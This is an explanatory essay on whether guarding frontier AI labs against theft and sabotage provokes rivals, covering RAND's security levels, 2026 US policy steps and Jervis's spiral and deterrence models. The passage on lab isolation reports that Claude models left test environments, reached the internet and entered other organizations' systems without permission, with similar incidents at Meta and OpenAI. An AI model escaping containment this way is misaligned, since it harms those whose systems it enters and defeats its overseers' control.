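# The security dilemma in protecting frontier AI labs

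## What it means to harden an AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that builds the most capable AI models of its time. Governments and companies now guard these labs against thieves, spies and saboteurs, and rival states are watching. The guards, fences and secrecy that keep intruders out could also shelter a project meant to put one country permanently ahead. A rival that suspects such a project has reason to race, to steal or to close its own labs to outsiders. Scholars of international relations call the general problem the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure.

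Hardening covers every measure that makes a lab harder to rob, spy on or sabotage, including partnership with the state for that purpose.

### What a lab has to protect

A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that make up a trained model. They are stored as files that cost almost nothing to copy, although producing them takes months on very expensive computers. Whoever holds a copy can run the model on their own machines, where the lab cannot switch it off, and can train away its safeguards. A thief would typically get in through a stolen password, a software flaw or a careless supplier, move across the network to the machines that store or run the model, and then send the files out without setting off an alarm.

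The last step, copying the model out of the lab, is awkward for a thief because the files are large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the lab caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same theft would take more than eighteen days, which gives the defenders time to notice.

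Such a cap does not protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training models, because they may fit in a short document or in an engineer's memory. A rival can hire the engineer, bribe a colleague, or read the lab's internal messages. The rival still needs chips and skilled people to use the method, but the method can help it build the next model as well as the current one, which stolen weights do not directly do.

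Computers and staff matter partly because they give access to these two targets. Attackers might tamper with equipment before delivery, or enter a data center to wreck machines or read weights from the memory of a running one. A foreign service might threaten an employee's relatives or place an agent on the payroll. Through distillation, a developer can also take some of a model's abilities without entering the building. It asks the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

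### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for this kind of protection comes from RAND, an American research organization with long ties to the Pentagon. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the class of attacker each should be able to stop, and gives a rough size and budget for each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
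|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber services | A hundred people, about a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

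The steps between levels are uneven, and moving from level 3 to level 4 means defending against governments instead of criminal gangs. Governments have spies, telecommunications networks and legal powers of their own. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet attainable and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Their scale measures only how well a lab protects its model weights, so a lab could score well and still lose its methods if a competitor hired its staff.

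Outsiders can't easily tell where the leading labs now stand on the scale, because a company that described its weak points precisely would help its attackers. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, and it excluded state programs that specifically target the company. That corresponds roughly to level 3. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) offered AI companies joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", along with technical support like that given to defense contractors. The offer suggests that officials did not think the labs could already hold off a state.

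Some evidence also suggests that isolation inside the labs is weak. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. Nobody stole weights in these cases, and the machines that hold the weights may have different defenses from the test environments. Still, the upper RAND levels depend on strict isolation, and isolation failed at three leading companies. Level 3 is a reasonable guess for the best-defended labs, which are probably still some way from levels 4 and 5.

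### Three families of hardening

The measures fall into three categories. Technical protection secures the machines through encryption, isolation, access rules, and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's 2025 standard included such limits and required two people to approve access to model weights.

Counterintelligence and staff screening focus on people. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had stepped up its vetting of staff and compartmentalized sensitive projects, so that employees had to check whether a colleague belonged to a project before discussing it. Such measures protect algorithmic secrets better than a firewall could. Because they fall on individuals, and many researchers in the field are foreign-born, they are also the security measures outsiders are most likely to see as suspicion of a nationality.

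Partnership with the state gives companies what they lack, above all secret intelligence about who is trying to break in. In the United States, under the June memorandum, the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the National Security Agency (NSA) are to form security partnerships with AI companies. This is the kind of hardening that looks ambiguous to a rival state. A company that encrypts its files looks like any bank, but one that plans its defenses with the NSA does not, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones.

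### The American steps of 2026

Washington took most of its steps within about four months. These steps differ a good deal in legal force, and people debating them in public have often blurred the difference.

President Donald Trump planned to take the earliest of these steps on May 21, but he called off the signing ceremony because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). On June 2 he signed a revised version without ceremony as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

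The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary framework. The test measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks, and the director of the NSA designates a model above a set threshold a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials and developers would then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could start repairing their systems early.

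This part of the order places duties only on federal agencies, and Section 3(c) expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The early access is mainly meant to protect everyone else from the model rather than to protect the model from theft. Trump does address theft in the statement of policy, where he lists protecting American intellectual property from adversaries alongside cultivating AI-enabled capabilities. A few lines earlier, he names "our global AI dominance" as something the country's cybersecurity effort should enhance. A foreign analyst could cite the same page as evidence of either defensive or offensive aims.

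Three days later, on June 5, came the memorandum, which deals with the guarding of labs more directly. In section 4(c) Trump gave the agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against malicious distillation. The partnerships may include:

- shared threat intelligence and joint exercises in which friendly teams attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
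- help with the vetting of personnel
- better physical and cyber security for data centers.

The word "willing" means that a lab can legally decline. Companies that sell to the security agencies have less freedom. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no vendor can disable or materially alter an AI system that American forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, attributes the anxiety behind such terms to the security agencies' reliance on AI infrastructure that they do not own.

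The memorandum is mostly about military and intelligence use, and only one paragraph covers security for labs. Its stated aim is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, and in section 4(e) Trump told the intelligence director to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. A classified annex was to follow within 90 days. Two published descriptions differ in emphasis, but both are accurate. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, written for an arms control journal, saw a more cautious and custodial stance in the two June directives. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai introduced the memorandum as an instruction to the military and the intelligence community to adopt AI faster.

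The binding step came from outside both documents. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, described the measure as a chaotic ban on use by foreigners. Its legal footing is uncertain. A Harvard Law Review blog essay calls the export regulations a strained fit for the purpose and notes that in May 2025 the Trump administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights.

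Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. It launched the model broadly after officials gave their approval in July. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress concludes from this sequence that the framework is voluntary in name only. He argues that no company will refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a "supply chain risk". The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), published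 in June, also describes the framework as licensing and raises the concern that the restrictions would help Chinese competitors.

This is a persuasive account of how releases worked that summer, but it goes too far as an account of the law. Legal commentary at Just Security holds that compulsory permits would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose them without it. OpenAI's compliance also shows less about its motive than Conner suggests, since a company with federal contracts has ordinary commercial reasons to comply. Conner's point about secrecy is stronger. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Chinese officials have little chance of confirming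 that the framework is harmless if American lawyers cannot tell what it requires.

A separate memorandum in August concerned private cyber operations. On September 19, Trump announced an "AI Force", comparing it to the Space Force, the military branch created during his first term. According to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026), its tasks were unclear, and a new branch of the armed forces would need an act of Congress. Klippenstein's *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (2026) collected reactions ranging from a congressman's call to move faster because China was moving fast to an industry representative's complaint that the plan would use the Pentagon to dominate the technology.

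The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October looks more like a White House committee than an army. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that its members would include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is apparently the same project under a new name, since Trump had ordered agencies in late September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that he would now also lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The announcement placed no known duty on any lab, but it was more significant as a signal, because the government had put its chief of intelligence in charge of a body with a military-sounding name.

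The White House also obtained a voluntary accord from six companies on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight of frontier models. Trump called it morally binding, but as Mascellino reported, it created no new regulatory requirements.

By the end of the year, federal agencies had firm orders, and companies with security contracts faced firm conditions. Other labs had received invitations, which they had to consider knowing that the government had once used export controls forcefully.

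### The rivals, and three views of the risk

The most important rivalry here is between the United States and China. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in advanced models, and that Chinese companies including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models. The exact size of the lead is hard to measure from outside, because comparisons of released models leave out any that labs in either country have not released.

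However large a lead is, the theft of one model could erase much of it. The leading American companies also have much more to protect than their Chinese rivals, because they keep the weights of their best models secret. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released major models with open weights, which anyone can download, so nobody needs to steal those.

There are three competing views of what would follow from hardening American AI labs. The first is that a rival that wants only security will see the hardening as a bid for dominance and respond in kind, leaving both countries less safe. The second is that weak security is the danger, because an ambitious rival will be tempted to take the lead by stealing from poorly guarded labs. The third is that China pursues advanced AI for its own reasons, such as growth, prestige and domestic control, and would continue to do so however American labs were guarded.

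## The security dilemma and Jervis's two models

Hardening AI labs could look like a bid for dominance, while weak security could invite theft. Both worries draw on an older argument about how wars start, which the American political scientist Robert Jervis put into its standard form in the 1970s as the spiral model and the deterrence model. The idea that a rival has its own reasons for acting gets less attention in this literature, but it appears as a separate term in mathematical models of arms races.

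### From Herz and Butterfield to Jervis

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in a 1950 article. A year later, the British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem as "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Butterfield argued that people feel their own fear vividly but find it very hard to imagine that the other side is just as afraid of them.

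Jervis built on both Butterfield and Herz. In an essay in Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler trace the spiral model to Butterfield's account of fear. They trace the deterrence model to Herz's caveat that the dilemma did not explain every conflict and that ambition might have driven Nazi Germany. They also recall an American scholar admitting at a conference around 2000 that he had until then believed Jervis invented the security dilemma.

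Jervis (1976) presented the models in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, where he argued that leaders form rigid images of their own and their opponents' intentions, and that these images make the dilemma worse. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) examined why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others.

### Why a promise is not enough

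Both works start from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority stands above states to make and enforce laws. If a rival breaks a promise, a government has no court to turn to. Even a sincere promise may be worth little later because, as Jervis pointed out, leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. New leaders take office, and new opportunities tempt those who had no hostile plans before. A careful government therefore watches what its rival could do as well as what it says.

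This would do little harm if defensive capabilities looked harmless, as they often do within a country. Only criminals have reason to be alarmed when someone puts bars on the windows or moves to a safer neighborhood. Jervis contrasts this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet that could do so could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Other countries had to take those threats into account whatever British ministers intended. Much of the dispute over AI labs is about whether their guards and firewalls are more like window bars, which don't threaten others, or more like that fleet, which could.

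### The spiral model

The spiral model describes two security seekers, states that arm or protect themselves only because they feel threatened. A typical exchange runs like this:

1. One state strengthens its defenses and assumes that everyone knows why.
2. Its rival can see the new capability but not the motive, and arms in reply.
3. The first state, sure that it threatens nobody, can find no innocent reason for the reply and concludes that the rival is hostile.
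4. It arms further or makes threats, often on the theory that its earlier measures were too mild.
5. The rival takes this as proof of what it feared, and the exchange starts again at a higher level of hostility.

The damage occurs because each side believes its own peaceful intentions are obvious. Jervis cites a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt targeted should remember the Biblical saying about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. Their reasoning implied that any Soviet objection to the treaty would be evidence of aggressive intent.

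Since fear drives the conflict, the advice to a government is to reduce fear by addressing the other side's legitimate grievances, offering concessions and avoiding threats.

In his teaching notes *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, on MIT OpenCourseWare, the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera gives three explanations for why leaders keep missing their own part in such exchanges. People tend to excuse their own aggressive acts as forced on them by circumstances, and they assume the other side knows this. Patriotic schoolbooks leave out past injuries to other countries, so their complaints sound like malice. Leaders also expect states to give in to threats, although threatened states more often resist.

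A spiral can also develop without any mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes spirals caused by blunders from tragic ones, in which a state knows that its measures will threaten and provoke others but sees no other way to be safe. Better communication might correct a blunder but can't help two governments that already understand each other. Van Evera would reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception. Jervis used the term more loosely, telling Booth and Wheeler in 2014 that he thought of the spiral model and the security dilemma as the same thing.

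In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, found a gap in the logic. He observed that if a rival's reply only cancels the first state's gain, that state has wasted money but is no less safe than before. He added that an ambiguous buildup should not make a rational rival more suspicious, because it reveals nothing about motive. Jervis's answer was that governments tend to assume the worst. Glaser accepted that this tendency would produce hostility but called it an error of judgment that leads to needlessly provocative policies.

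The standard case is the rivalry between Britain and Germany before 1914. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, Britain objected that the fleet could only be an offensive weapon. Foreign Secretary Edward Grey reasoned that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. But Germans saw that in any quarrel the British navy could hold their colonies and trade hostage. Jervis judged the British position half correct, since Germany did intend its fleet as an instrument against Britain.

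British officials disagreed at the time about German aims. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a memorandum warning of the danger from Germany, and Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the office, wrote a rebuttal. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, conceded that historians still cannot be sure whether the view of Germany that guided British policy was right. Even evidence that German leaders wanted a war would not settle the matter, because a critic of the spiral model would also have to show that insecurity was not the reason they wanted it, as Glaser (1992) pointed out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*. The case illustrates the spiral model well, but it is weak evidence that a spiral caused the war.

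### The deterrence model

In the deterrence model, the adversary is an expansionist state, one that would seek gains at others' expense even if it felt safe. It begins by testing its opponents, often over something small. They give way, expecting the concession to satisfy it. The expansionist state concludes that its threats worked and makes a larger demand. Eventually its opponents decide they have conceded enough and warn that they will fight, but their earlier concessions make the warning hard to believe. The expansionist state ignores the warning and pushes further, which starts a war.

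Van Evera points out in his notes that the deterrence model requires two misperceptions, while the spiral model requires only one. The defenders wrongly expect concessions to improve the other side's behavior, and the aggressor then wrongly expects the defenders to keep conceding. Under the deterrence model, defenders should stand firm early, while a threat is still easy to make and believable.

The name causes some confusion, because deterrence theory in general says much less than this. Glaser lists five further assumptions in the model:

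- The adversary is highly expansionist.
- The two sides have few interests in common.
- The adversary already knows that the defender has no aggressive plans.
- It takes concessions as a sign of weakness.
- It judges the defender's resolve on one issue by its conduct on others.

The models differ most in their assumptions about what the adversary knows. An adversary that already knows the defender is harmless has no reason to fear the defender's arms, so the defender can build as many as it likes without provoking it.

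Britain's appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s is the standard case. Many in Britain had come to see the First World War as an avoidable mistake. Jervis argued that this was partly why they were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its borders. In 1938 Britain and France let Hitler take the German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia, and within six months he had occupied Prague. By the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight, even though it had promised to defend Poland.

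Even this case fits the deterrence model imperfectly. The opponents of appeasement saw Hitler more clearly than the appeasers did but, as Jervis noted, they failed to see that he could not be stopped without a war. If the British and French governments had understood him, they would have fought earlier, when the military balance was in their favor. Firmness might have led to a shorter and less terrible war, but probably not to the peace that the model predicts.

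### When good advice does harm

Threatening a security seeker confirms its fears, and making concessions to an expansionist state feeds its ambitions. The choice does not always matter this much. Van Evera's notes allow for situations in which threats and concessions would both work, and others in which neither would. The choice is critical when one would work and the other would make things worse, which the notes describe as common.

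Governments don't easily learn from experience that they chose the wrong model. If threats make the other side more hostile, a government that believes in firmness can conclude that it should have been firmer, while one that believes in conciliation can blame new demands after a concession on some grievance it left unaddressed. Jervis thought both errors might have occurred between the world wars. By insisting on a high level of security after 1918, France may have worsened relations with Germany in the 1920s. Britain, having learned to worry about needless conflict, then treated an aggressive Germany as an insecure state.

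Van Evera's notes offer four conditions for choosing between the models.

The most important factor is whether the other state is an aggressor and, if so, whether it sees itself as one. An aggressor that recognizes its own aggression will assume that others recognize it too, and will take any concession as weakness. But some aggressors forget each aggressive act as soon as it is over. Van Evera's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, and he thinks appeasement may be safer with such a state.

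The legitimacy of the other state's claims matters for a similar reason. Conceding to a claim that both sides regard as groundless invites more such claims, but the precedent is narrow if both regard the claim as fair.

Concessions to a strong state are also riskier, because its leaders are more likely to believe that their threats produced the concessions.

Finally, it matters whether the resources at stake are cumulative, meaning that holding them makes it easier to take others. Conceding such resources makes the other state more capable, which can expand its aims. Model weights may be cumulative, since a state could use a capable model to help build a better one.

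The list is useful, but applying it requires knowing a good deal about the rival's aims, which are usually what is in dispute. According to Good Authority's *Good to know spiral and deterrence in international conflicts*, scholars have given little guidance on when either model is likely to dominate.

Glaser classifies states by whether they feel insecure and whether they have what he calls greedy, or expansionist, motives. The spiral model covers states that are insecure but not greedy, and the deterrence model covers states that are greedy but secure. Neither covers states that are both insecure and greedy, which Glaser argues is the most important omission. Threats make such a state more frightened, and concessions may encourage it to demand more.

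Jervis had mostly described individuals who learn or fail to learn. Glaser adds that a defender's military policy can also shift the balance of power inside the rival's government. A threatening step by one country might strengthen the hard-liners in another without changing anyone's mind.

A strong defense that is unsuited to attack would be a sensible response to an adversary that is both insecure and greedy, because it denies the adversary gains without making it much more afraid. Glaser notes that a government unsure which model applies may choose the same policy. The policy depends on such a defense being available and affordable, and Glaser does not rule out offensive forces in every case.

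The theorist Randall Schweller objects that once a greedy state exists, there is no security dilemma, only a real threat. This is true if the greedy state is also secure and everyone knows it. But when states are unsure about one another's motives, security seekers can still frighten each other while guarding against a greedy state that may not exist. Jervis accepted that the two models were simplifications, and he argued in later work that a state could be a security seeker on one issue and greedy on another, or could change over time.

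### The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the 1978 article, Jervis used two games to show how states with compatible aims can fail to cooperate. The Stag Hunt comes from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters will eat well if they all hold their posts around a stag, but if any of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. For states, cooperating means staying disarmed and defecting means arming.

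| Outcome for a state | Rank in the Stag Hunt | Rank in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | 4 | 4 |

In the Stag Hunt, a state's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other to cooperate. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 4 points, defecting alone 3, mutual defection 2 and cooperating alone 1, and that *p* is the probability that the other state cooperates. Cooperating then has an average value of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and defecting 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so cooperation is the better choice if *p* is above one half. Now suppose that cooperating alone is a disaster worth −5 points instead of 1. Cooperation is then the better choice only if *p* is above seven eighths. Both states still prefer mutual cooperation, but a one-in-five chance of betrayal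 is now enough to make them arm.

Jervis considered this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. States that can survive a betrayal can wait and see what others do. He cited the American debate over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

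In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust doesn't help, because defection yields a better result at every value of *p*. If the game repeats indefinitely, the prospect of future gains can make cooperation worthwhile. If mutual defection becomes the worst result for both sides, the game becomes Chicken, and each player tries to convince the other that it will not back down.

A pure security seeker that faces a greedy state may come to value expansion as a means of safety. According to Glaser, this turns its Stag Hunt preferences into those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of his colleagues in game theory objected that a player's payoffs should not depend on who the opponent is, and he agreed that a proper treatment would need a game with several rounds.

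The table also suggests ways to make cooperation more likely. Governments can inspect each other's forces, or split a large bargain into small ones so that a single betrayal does little damage. They can also make the other side less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American defense analysts argued that both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a government that does not expect to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has less reason to fire first. Jervis added that a rival could use this protection as a shield while acting against one's interests elsewhere.

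### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of weather forecasting, wrote down a simple model of how two states arm against each other. If *x* is one state's level of armament and *y* is its rival's, the rate at which each changes is

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The term *ay* is reaction, meaning that the first state arms faster the more weapons its rival has. The term *mx* is restraint, and it has a minus sign because the cost and burden of a large arsenal slow further arming. The constant *g* is grievance, which covers every reason to arm that would remain if the rival had no weapons. The letters *b*, *n* and *h* are the rival's equivalents of *a*, *m* and *g*.

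Suppose that the two states are identical, with restraint and grievance both equal to 1, and that they start from the same level. Since *x* and *y* are then always equal, the equations reduce to

dx/dt = (a − 1)x + 1

Armament stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at *x* = 1/(1 − *a*).

| Strength of reaction, *a* | Where armament settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
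| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 | Never; it rises at a steady rate |
| Above 1 | Never; it rises faster and faster |

A modest reaction therefore raises the level of armament without causing a runaway race. But small changes matter a great deal as *a* approaches 1, where reaction overcomes restraint.

Grievance corresponds to independent drive, a motive that would remain if the rival did nothing. In this example, if *g* were zero and *a* were below 1, both arsenals would shrink toward zero. Reacting to the rival can amplify a drive to arm, but it can't sustain one alone unless the reaction is strong enough to overcome restraint.

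An observer can't tell from a state's level of armament which term produced it. A state may settle at 2 because its reaction is 0.5 and its grievance is 1, or because it does not react at all and its grievance is 2. To tell these cases apart, the observer would have to see how the state responds when the other side changes its armament. If the other side disarmed completely, the state that reacts would fall from 2 to 1, and the state that doesn't would stay at 2. One country's restraint can thus have a large effect, a partial effect or none.

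The equations also do not distinguish between the motives that *g* contains, such as a wish for conquest and a wish for economic growth, although only the first makes a state expansionist.

Richardson himself said that his equations described what people "would do if they did not stop to think". Poast (2021) recounts in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* that Jervis seized on this remark. The equations have fixed coefficients, so they can't capture leaders growing more frightened or coming to their senses. Jervis still found that the theory fitted the years before 1914 well, when European defense budgets responded sharply to each other.

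### The four worlds

Jervis then asked what makes the reaction strong or weak, and answered with two variables.

The offense-defense balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. If a dollar spent on defense offsets more than a dollar spent on offense, a state can answer a rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival can answer with one smaller still, and the arms race dies down. In Richardson's terms, a defensive advantage keeps reaction weaker than restraint. The balance also affects crises, because if whoever strikes first is likely to win, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack first.

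Distinguishability is how well an observer can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. When the difference is visible, an actor that only wants security can protect itself without frightening others, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by what it buys. Jervis thought that this nearly eliminates the dilemma, while a defensive advantage could only reduce it.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
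|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | World 1: doubly dangerous. Security seekers must behave like aggressors. | World 2: the dilemma remains, but states may find policies that keep all of them fairly safe. |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | World 3: no dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get some warning of it. | World 4: doubly stable. |

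Europe before 1914 came closest to the first world. Generals and ministers remembered the short, decisive wars that had unified Germany and expected the next war to be similar, so each army planned to move first. Trenches and machine guns had in fact given defenders an enormous advantage, and Jervis argued that if leaders had understood this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. By his account, Europe could have been in the fourth world during the decade before the war, and the belief that it was in the first helped cause the war.

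Jervis thought that the second world matched most periods of history, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies that support a fortress can also attack. His examples of the third and fourth worlds come from nuclear strategy. Missiles on submarines can be used to retaliate against cities but are poorly suited to destroying the other side's submarines. Two countries that relied on them could both feel secure, as in the fourth world, as long as neither became good at hunting submarines. If both did, they would be in the third world, where attacking has the advantage but a peaceful state could still visibly choose not to pursue it.

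### The dispute over offense and defense

Critics have doubted for almost a century that anyone can draw these distinctions. At the interwar disarmament talks, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even without a fine line, practical people could recognize what lay well to either side of it.

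Jervis sided mostly with Simon. He proposed that defense essentially means keeping others out of one's territory, so a purely defensive weapon can do this without being able to enter theirs. Forts and fixed guns qualify. Weapons that depend on surprise or are especially good at breaking fortifications are usually offensive. He thought observers could at least ask, for most weapons, whether the offensive uses outweighed the defensive ones.

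However, the hard cases in Jervis's own article mean that a foreign observer could correctly identify a measure as defensive and still be unsure what it was for. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they protected its advancing troops. An aggressor may also want a solid defense before it moves. According to Winston Churchill, the German foreign minister explained in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border and France could not enter, the countries of Central Europe would begin to reconsider their foreign policies. A state seeking security may also want offensive weapons, for example to help an ally or recover lost ground.

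Measuring whether offense or defense has the advantage is harder still. Governments misjudged it before both world wars, and Jervis admitted there was no simple way to determine it. Analysts first thought the 1973 Arab-Israeli war had shown the superiority of defense, but Jervis looked more closely and could not reach a firm judgment. Glaser acknowledged that writers had used the term "offense-defense balance" in confusingly different ways. The political scientist James Fearon argued in a 1995 paper that the frequency of war over long historical periods contradicts the theory's predictions.

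Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann gave the fullest reply in the late 1990s. They defined the balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent on the forces that protect it. They argued that analysts can estimate this ratio for a particular pair of states because military planners already make similar estimates when they work out who would win a campaign. This is convincing for a specific campaign with known forces, but much less so for claims about a whole era or technology. It also does not help if leaders act on a mistaken belief about the balance, as they did in 1914.

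The fourth world may also be less reassuring than Jervis believed. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defense has a clear advantage, all states adopt it, even greedy ones, so a defensive posture reveals little about motive. A state can then prove its good intentions only by making large concessions. In his account, states can safely reveal their motives only if offense and defense look different and neither has the advantage.

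Scholars developed these ideas for armies that take and hold territory. An attack on an AI lab could mean copying its model or wrecking its data center, and a country might also use a finished model to attack a rival. Defense might be easy against one of these and hopeless against another, so a general claim that AI favors offense or defense means little unless its author specifies the kind of attack.

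## The view that locking down labs looks like a bid for dominance

The spiral model is a reason for caution about hardening AI labs if the United States and China both mainly want to be safe. The spiral would involve a series of separate steps, each of which happens only under certain conditions.

| Link | What must hold |
|---|---|
| A lab closes itself off, so outsiders learn less about its progress. | The security measures hide the lab's results as well as its weights and methods, and the rival has no other good source. |
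| The lab is now secret and valuable, so the state moves in. | Officials want influence over the lab in return for protection, and the rival can see that they have it. |
| The state has moved in, so the rival assumes the worst. | The rival believes that a lead in AI could be decisive, and takes secrecy as a sign of bad intentions. |
| The rival assumes the worst, so it closes its own labs and speeds up. | It has the chips and money to go faster, and was not already going as fast as it could. |
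| The rival speeds up, so the first state sees proof of hostility. | The first state overlooks its own part in the exchange. |

Hiding a lab's progress is harder than hiding its weights. Companies sell access to their models, so every release shows rivals roughly what a lab can do, and satellites can observe the construction of the largest data centers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American development closely and that American security probably won't be good enough to prevent it. But outsiders see much less of a model that a lab keeps for its own use or shows only to officials. If governments routinely see models first, models could stay hidden from outsiders for longer.

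A frightened rival also needs the means to speed up. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI points out in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. An order from Beijing to hurry might achieve little at first. But a state that can't catch up by building has more reason to try theft or sabotage, so the chip shortage could change the form of China's response without making it safer.

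The final link needs the least help, as Acheson's testimony about NATO showed.

### Why AI could sharpen the dilemma

AI might create a worse security dilemma than earlier technologies, mainly because countries fear falling behind for good. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some analysts expect AGI to speed up its own improvement and soon lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly everything. If this took only months, the leading country might gain a lead nobody could close. In the most alarming scenario, it could locate a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile shield without gaps, and no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation.

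The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming strike on a nuclear power reliable. In an essay in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that the defender has too many good countermeasures. It can move launchers at random, overwhelm sensors with decoys, and deliver bombs by means other than missiles. Nobody could rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, so no leader could be confident that it would work. This argument is convincing about what AI could do to a well-prepared nuclear power, but less reassuring about what leaders will fear. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is.

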